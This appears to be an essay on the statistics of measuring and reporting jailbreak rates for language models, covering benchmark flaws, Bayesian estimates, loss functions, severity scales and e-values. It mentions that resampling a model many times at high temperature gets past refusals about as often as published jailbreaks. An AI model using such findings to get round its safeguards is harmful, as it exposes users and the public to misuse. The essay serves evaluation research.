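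Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack varied the model's sampling settings and had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the second had one. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better. When they repeated the experiment, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings that had supposedly made the model more vulnerable.

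They also sent each of 160 harmful requests 50 times to Llama 2, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two sets of results used different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness came from repetition.

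*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that rewrites the request with a science-fiction attack. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 responses per request and the science-fiction attack had one, but it trailed by 50 points when each had at most five. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

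A jailbreak rate can mislead if the requests used to measure it are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a well-known study had used to test OpenAI's ban on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. A success rate above 80% on such requests is not evidence of a serious weakness.

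By these standards, the comparison between auto mode and GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly good, because both systems faced the same scenarios the same number of times, through the same browser tools. The comparison between Anthropic's 0% and the researcher's 60% to 80% can't be used to measure whether auto mode became less safe in August.

### Size compared with the choice of estimate

The last column of the table gives the distance between the posterior mean and median, under a uniform prior, in each of the examples.

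| Source of error | Example | Effect on the reported rate | Mean and median differ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses | 58 flagged in 2,000, true rate 1% | 1.9 points | 0.02 points |
| Choice of judge | Translation attack, 150 cases | 93 points | 0.2 points |
| Dependence | 0 in 720 treated as 0 in 72 | 1.2 points | 0.04 to 0.4 points |
| Sample of attacks | 0 in 72 against 10 in 15 | 63 points | 0.4 to 0.6 points |

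For 0 successes in 20 attempts, the mean and median differ by 1.3 points, which is more than either estimate changed because of the good judge's errors. The choice of estimate therefore matters most in very small tests with reliable verdicts. Small tests are also the easiest to judge reliably, because a person can read all 20 responses. In the test with 2,000 attempts, a person could remove the false alarms by reading the 58 flagged responses, but would have to read the other 1,942 to find the two or so jailbreaks that the judge missed.

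## Should the loss function decide the reported number?

The argument for letting the loss function choose the published jailbreak rate has four premises:

1. Publishing a rate is a decision, and publishing a wrong one has costs.
2. Someone can write those costs down.
3. One cost function suits everyone who will use the number.
4. The posterior is sound.

If all four hold, the evaluator should publish the Bayes estimate, because no other number has a lower expected loss. A company that tests its own model to plan staffing comes close to meeting them. A public report usually does not, mainly because its readers use the number for different purposes. Judge errors, dependent attempts and unrepresentative attacks can also make the posterior wrong. The rest of this section assumes the posterior is sound, because better testing would not fix the problems with the other three premises.

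### Publishing as a decision

*The Bayesian Way* gives the formal case for treating estimation as a decision. It starts from five axioms about rational preferences, including that preferences are transitive (a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and that new information does not change which of two certain outcomes a person prefers. The axioms imply that a rational person's beliefs obey the rules of probability and that the person always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

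An evaluator publishing a rate has options and preferences about what happens next. A low rate can help a developer release a model, and a high one can drive customers away. However, these consequences depend on what other people do with the number. Keller and colleagues call an estimate a "decision", but acknowledge that somebody must take a further step to reach the operational decision. In their light-bulb example, the maker releases a batch as normal if it estimates that at least 15% of the bulbs will last two years, so estimates of 20% and 75% have the same result for the company.

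If a developer will release any model with a reported jailbreak rate below 5%, then reports of 0%, 3.2% and 4.5% after 20 failed attempts all lead to release, so the developer's actual loss gives no reason to prefer one of the three. Under squared or absolute error, by contrast, almost any change in the report changes the loss.

### Putting a price on errors

The axioms can also be used to measure losses. They require any outcome between the best and the worst to be exactly as attractive as some gamble between those two. An evaluator could ask a regulator to compare a guaranteed one-month delay in releasing a harmless model with a small chance of approving a model that then helps with a serious cyberattack. If the regulator is indifferent when that chance is 1%, the delay is a hundredth as bad as the attack.

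Few regulators could say confidently whether their answer was 1%, which would make the attack 100 times as bad as the delay, or 5%, which would make it 20 times as bad. If they weighted underestimates against overestimates by these ratios, the best number to report after 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials would be 19.7% with the ratio of 100 and 13.5% with the ratio of 20.

Keller and colleagues note that an engineer may not have the true loss function, because the decision-maker may not have supplied one or the exact losses may be hard to work out. They suggest thinking about regret instead, meaning the extra loss from a decision compared with the best one available, because people find this easier to specify than total losses. They plot three possible substitutes for the true loss from misjudging a small probability: squared error, squared error in the logarithm, and an absolute error that counts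 ten times as much in one direction. For 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the best report is 4.5% under squared error, 2.6% under squared error in the logarithm, and 10.8% under the absolute error with the extra weight on underestimates. An evaluator could defend any of these losses, but the highest report is about four times the lowest.

Some of the difficulty is political. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions the industry body's members are still working on, and calls for public discussion and input from a wide range of stakeholders. An evaluator who privately decides how heavily to weigh underestimates against overestimates, and publishes only the resulting rate, has decided part of that trade-off for everyone else.

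### Frequency and severity

A loss that compares the reported rate with the true rate also ignores how much harm each successful jailbreak does. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
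- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is at level 0, however often it works. Reviewers can also raise the level because of a single very severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious then if it made a model find the flaw before any other tool could. It would be at level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

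Severity can outweigh frequency. Suppose one model gives way to level 1 jailbreaks in 5% of attempts and another to level 4 jailbreaks in 1%. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the second model's expected harm per attempt is 25 times the first's, or about five times if each level is only three times as serious. Anthropic does not specify the multiple.

If the harm from separate attacks simply adds up, the expected harm per attempt is the severity multiplied by the posterior mean, which favours reporting the mean. But a small test provides little evidence about the worst cases. Suppose 20 attempts produce one level 1 jailbreak and no level 4 jailbreaks, and the evaluator gives each level its own uniform prior. The posterior mean is 9.1% for level 1 and 4.5% for level 4. If each level is five times as severe as the one below, level 4 accounts for 98% of the expected harm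 from the two levels, even though the test produced no level 4 jailbreaks. Switching to the Jeffreys prior nearly halves the total. The estimate of harm therefore depends mostly on the prior and the severity weights.

Developers and outside testers also disagree about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, the testing organisation he leads, but contest the severity of its findings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system in November 2026, similar to the one security researchers use for software flaws. A common scale should make these disputes easier to settle, but readers would still have to decide how many minor jailbreaks are as bad as a critical one.

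### Readers with different losses

Even if every jailbreak were equally harmful, readers would need different information from the same test. Hypothetical model C had 0 successful jailbreaks in 20 attempts, and hypothetical model D had 19 in 500. The table shows what three readers would want to know about them, using a uniform prior.

| Reader | Question | Model C | Model D | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
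| Company forecasting incidents | How many successes should we expect in 10,000 attempts? | 455 | 398 | D |
| Regulator applying a 5% limit | How likely is the true rate to exceed 5%? | 34% | 13% | D |
| Buyer comparing models | How likely is this model to be the safer of the two? | 57% | 43% | C |

Model C is probably safer than model D, but it is also more likely to have a high jailbreak rate, because its short test leaves a long upper tail. The company can use the posterior mean as its forecast. The regulator and the buyer need probabilities, which they cannot calculate from a mean, median or MAP alone. Buyers can also have different loss functions. A buyer who pays for the damage from each successful attack should compare expected numbers of successes, as the company does, and choose D.

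The regulator's case shows how little the choice of estimate can matter to a decision. After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the mean, median and MAP are all below 5%, so the model passes whichever of them the evaluator publishes. Yet there is a 34% chance that the true rate is above the limit. Let A be the cost of approving a model that is over the limit and B the cost of blocking one that is under it. The regulator should approve the model if

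P(p > 5%) × A < P(p ≤ 5%) × B

With a 34% chance that the rate exceeds the limit, approval is right only if wrongful approval is less than about 1.9 times as bad as wrongful refusal. A regulator who thinks it is nine times as bad would approve only if the chance were below 10%. After n attempts with no successes, that chance is 0.95^(n + 1), which first falls below 10% at n = 44. If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator needs 76 attempts in total to get below 10%.

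A stricter rule also blocks some good models. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 36% chance of at least one jailbreak in 44 attempts. If the regulator lets the evaluator extend the test to 76 attempts after a single jailbreak, this model passes 85% of the time, while one with a true rate of 6% passes 9% of the time. Under a rule that requires only 20 failed attempts, the 6% model would pass 29% of the time.

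The regulator also has to specify the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% is only 15% after 20 failed attempts, and 27 failed attempts are enough to bring it below 10%. A developer who could choose the prior could therefore run 27 attempts instead of 44.

### Reporting evidence and leaving the decision to readers

One response to these difficulties is to publish the number of attempts, the number of successes, the prior and an interval, and let readers apply their own losses. The idea has roots in an old dispute among statisticians. In 1955 John Tukey gave a dinner talk, published in 1960, on the difference between decisions and conclusions. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) reports that he worried about decision theory taking over all of statistics.

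For Tukey, to make a decision is to "act for the present as if" something were true. People can do this while very uncertain, and can even act on two incompatible assumptions at once. Lakens gives the example of someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion, by contrast, is a statement scientists reach without considering the consequences and accept until unusually strong evidence counts against it.

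Tukey defended conclusions mostly on practical grounds. Science is highly decentralised, and scientists can no longer meet in one room to agree on what to do, so they need results they can pass on to people whose plans they do not know. An evaluator who publishes a jailbreak rate is in much the same position. However, Tukey also wanted low error rates before anyone drew a conclusion. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 failed attempts support only the weak conclusion that the rate is below about 14%.

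Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, accepts the distinction as a description but thinks it is too unclear to guide the choice of method. Lakens finds it more useful, but admits that conclusions and decisions are hard to separate in a long line of research. He would like to build only on established findings, but often has to decide that a weaker one is worth building on. Evaluators also have to decide which attacks to include, how strict the judge should be and how wide an interval to publish, and each choice makes some errors more likely and others less likely.

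The best argument for reporting evidence comes from decision theory itself. In *A Model of Scientific Communication*, Andrews and Shapiro (2022) compare two ways of judging a report. Decision risk is a reader's expected loss if they have to adopt the reported number. Communication risk is a reader's expected loss if they first combine the report with their own beliefs and then make their own choice.

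Decision risk and communication risk can rank the same reports in opposite orders. Andrews and Shapiro give the example of a trial of deworming drugs, which everyone agrees cannot make children gain less weight. In a small trial, the treated children may still do worse by chance. One real trial reported that 15 treated children gained an average of 0.9 kg, while 14 who received a placebo gained 1.0 kg. Under squared error, a researcher who replaces every negative estimate with zero has a lower decision risk, since zero must be closer to the truth. But that researcher has a higher communication risk, because a very negative estimate is stronger evidence of a small effect than a slightly negative one, and readers who prefer zero can make the replacement themselves.

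In a second example, several treatments do equally well in a trial. A researcher who must choose for everyone can pick one at random, but a researcher writing a report should say the trial was inconclusive, because some readers already have a reason to favour one of the treatments.

The distinction disappears if all readers have the same beliefs and losses, since the researcher can then report the best decision. Andrews and Shapiro also think the decision standard fits some real cases better, such as a government committee that chooses which treatment to reimburse for all practitioners. A regulator that sets one release limit for every developer is similar, but a public leaderboard has a much more varied audience.

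By the communication standard, the posterior mean, median and MAP are equally good reports of a jailbreak test, provided the evaluator also publishes the number of attempts, the prior and the name of the estimate. With 20 attempts and a uniform prior, a mean of 4.5% means there were no successes, and 9.1% means there was one. Each median and each MAP also corresponds to only one number of successes. Readers can therefore work out the number of successes and calculate whatever they need, so the evaluator doesn't need a loss function to choose which estimate to report.

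Leaving out the number of attempts misleads readers far more than choosing the "wrong" estimate does, because the same estimate can come from very different amounts of evidence. A posterior mean of 4.5% could come from 0 successes in 20 attempts or from 9 in 218. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 11% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

### One number anyway

However, most readers will not do any of these calculations. Gray Swan ranks 54 models on its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks by a single figure. The summary of *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, highlights success rates of 98% to 100%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the minimum standard that accompanies FAR.AI's ranking a requirement for public procurement. It also warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety",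 but readers can repeat a ranking more easily than that warning.

If an evaluator publishes only the counts, somebody will probably divide 0 by 20 and report a jailbreak rate of 0%. Of the three estimates, 0% has the highest expected loss under both squared and absolute error. Publishing the counts is still right, but it is better to publish an estimate beside them, because the evaluator can then choose a figure that is less misleading on its own.

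### Naming the target in advance

Gneiting offers a way to publish one number without claiming that it suits everyone. The full results of his asset-price simulation show what goes wrong when nobody says what the number is for. The statistician is the informed forecaster who reports the true mean, the pessimist always reports 0.05, and the optimist always reports 5. "Mr. Bayes" has the same information as the statistician and also knows how he will be scored. Lower scores are better. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the forecast.

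| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error only because the statistician reports the mean instead of the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean. The optimist beats the statistician on relative error, which favours high forecasts because it divides by the forecast. The best report under that score is 2.366 times the mean. Mr. Bayes makes these adjustments and has the lowest score in every column, tied with the statistician on squared error.

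Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the scoring rule in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best report, or name the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and use a scoring rule for which that target is the best report. Brehmer (2017) explains in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that, when the rule matches the target in this way and lower scores earn higher rewards, forecasters have an incentive to report what they really believe the target to be.

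Suppose an agency asks three evaluators for "the jailbreak rate" of a model that has resisted 20 attempts. Even with the same data and prior, they could reply 0% (the MAP), 3.2% (the posterior median) and 4.5% (the posterior mean). If the agency asks for the posterior mean, all three will say 4.5%. An evaluator with a different prior might say 2.4%, but the agency would then know that the evaluators disagreed about the model and could ask why. It could also compare their forecasts with the results of further attempts, using squared error or the logarithmic score.

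Under this remedy, the agency still has to decide which target to name. If its concern is a 5% limit, it should ask for the probability that the rate exceeds 5%. The answers would be harder to score, because the agency would need a much longer test to find out whether the rate was over the limit. But the agency that has to make the decision would choose the target, and other readers would know which question the evaluators had answered.

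### Choosing the loss after the data

Naming the target in advance also makes it harder for a developer to pick whichever estimate makes its model look safest. But a developer testing a single model can still favor a low number by committing to the MAP before the test, because with a uniform prior and a raw rate below 50%, the MAP is always the lowest of the three estimates. Announcing this choice in advance lets readers see it but doesn't justify it.

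Choosing the estimate after seeing the data helps a developer more when comparing models. C's developer can claim a lower jailbreak rate than D's by publishing the MAP or the median, and D's developer can claim the opposite by publishing the mean. If one of 20 attempts had jailbroken C, D would look safer by all three estimates, and C's developer would have to look for another measure. The most flattering estimate also depends on which rate is reported. After 20 failed attempts, the MAP is lowest for the per-attempt rate, but the mean is lowest for the 100-attempt rate, at 82.6%.

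Changing the loss after seeing the data can be honest. The posterior does not depend on the loss, so a company that learns after the test that successful attacks will cost more than it expected can use the same posterior to make a new decision. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) mentions this Bayesian approach, choosing the action with the lowest posterior loss, as one alternative to traditional hypothesis testing. Readers are misled when a developer picks a loss to get a preferred number and they assume that the loss was chosen before the data were seen.

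Bayesian decisions of this kind are only as good as the prior. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) studies decision-makers who want a guarantee that does not need a prior. In its example, a health authority tests the hypothesis that a vaccine works poorly. If the hypothesis is true, the authority wants its expected loss to be at most ℓ. In that case, the loss would be 20ℓ for vaccinating everyone over 60, 100ℓ for everyone over 40, and 500ℓ for the whole population.

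A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. If the authority is considering only the first action, it can act whenever the p-value is at most 0.05, because 0.05 × 20ℓ is ℓ. The corresponding cutoffs for the other two actions are 0.01 and 0.002. But if the authority waits for the p-value and then takes the most drastic action that the cutoffs allow, its expected loss is

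0.04 × 20ℓ + 0.008 × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ

This is 2.6 times the bound, and with more possible actions it can grow without limit. Grünwald shows that the guarantee can also fail when each decision has only two options but somebody chooses the losses after seeing the data. Standard confidence intervals have the same weakness, so an evaluator who publishes one and leaves the decision to readers has not given them a guarantee that covers every later use.

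Grünwald's solution is to publish an e-value, a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The reader can then take any action whose loss under the hypothesis is at most the e-value times ℓ. If the hypothesis is true, the expected loss can't exceed ℓ, however the reader chose the action.

An e-value for a jailbreak limit can compare the hypothesis that the true rate is at least 5% with a lower rate chosen before the test, such as 1%. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99/0.95 for each failed attempt and by 0.01/0.05 for each successful one. This is a valid e-value because the average multiplier is 1 if the true rate is exactly 5% and below 1 if it is higher. After 20 failures and no successes, the e-value is 2.3. A regulator could then approve the model if the loss from wrongful approval would be at most 2.3 times its bound, even if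 it worked out that loss only after reading the results. Reaching an e-value of 10 takes 56 failures in a row, and a single success divides the e-value by five.

Researchers have developed e-values systematically only since 2019, and Grünwald warns that many standard statistical problems still lack good ones. For a single jailbreak rate the calculation takes one line, but the evaluator has to choose the comparison rate before the test. Choosing 1% or 3% afterwards, depending on which gives the higher e-value, would invalidate the guarantee.
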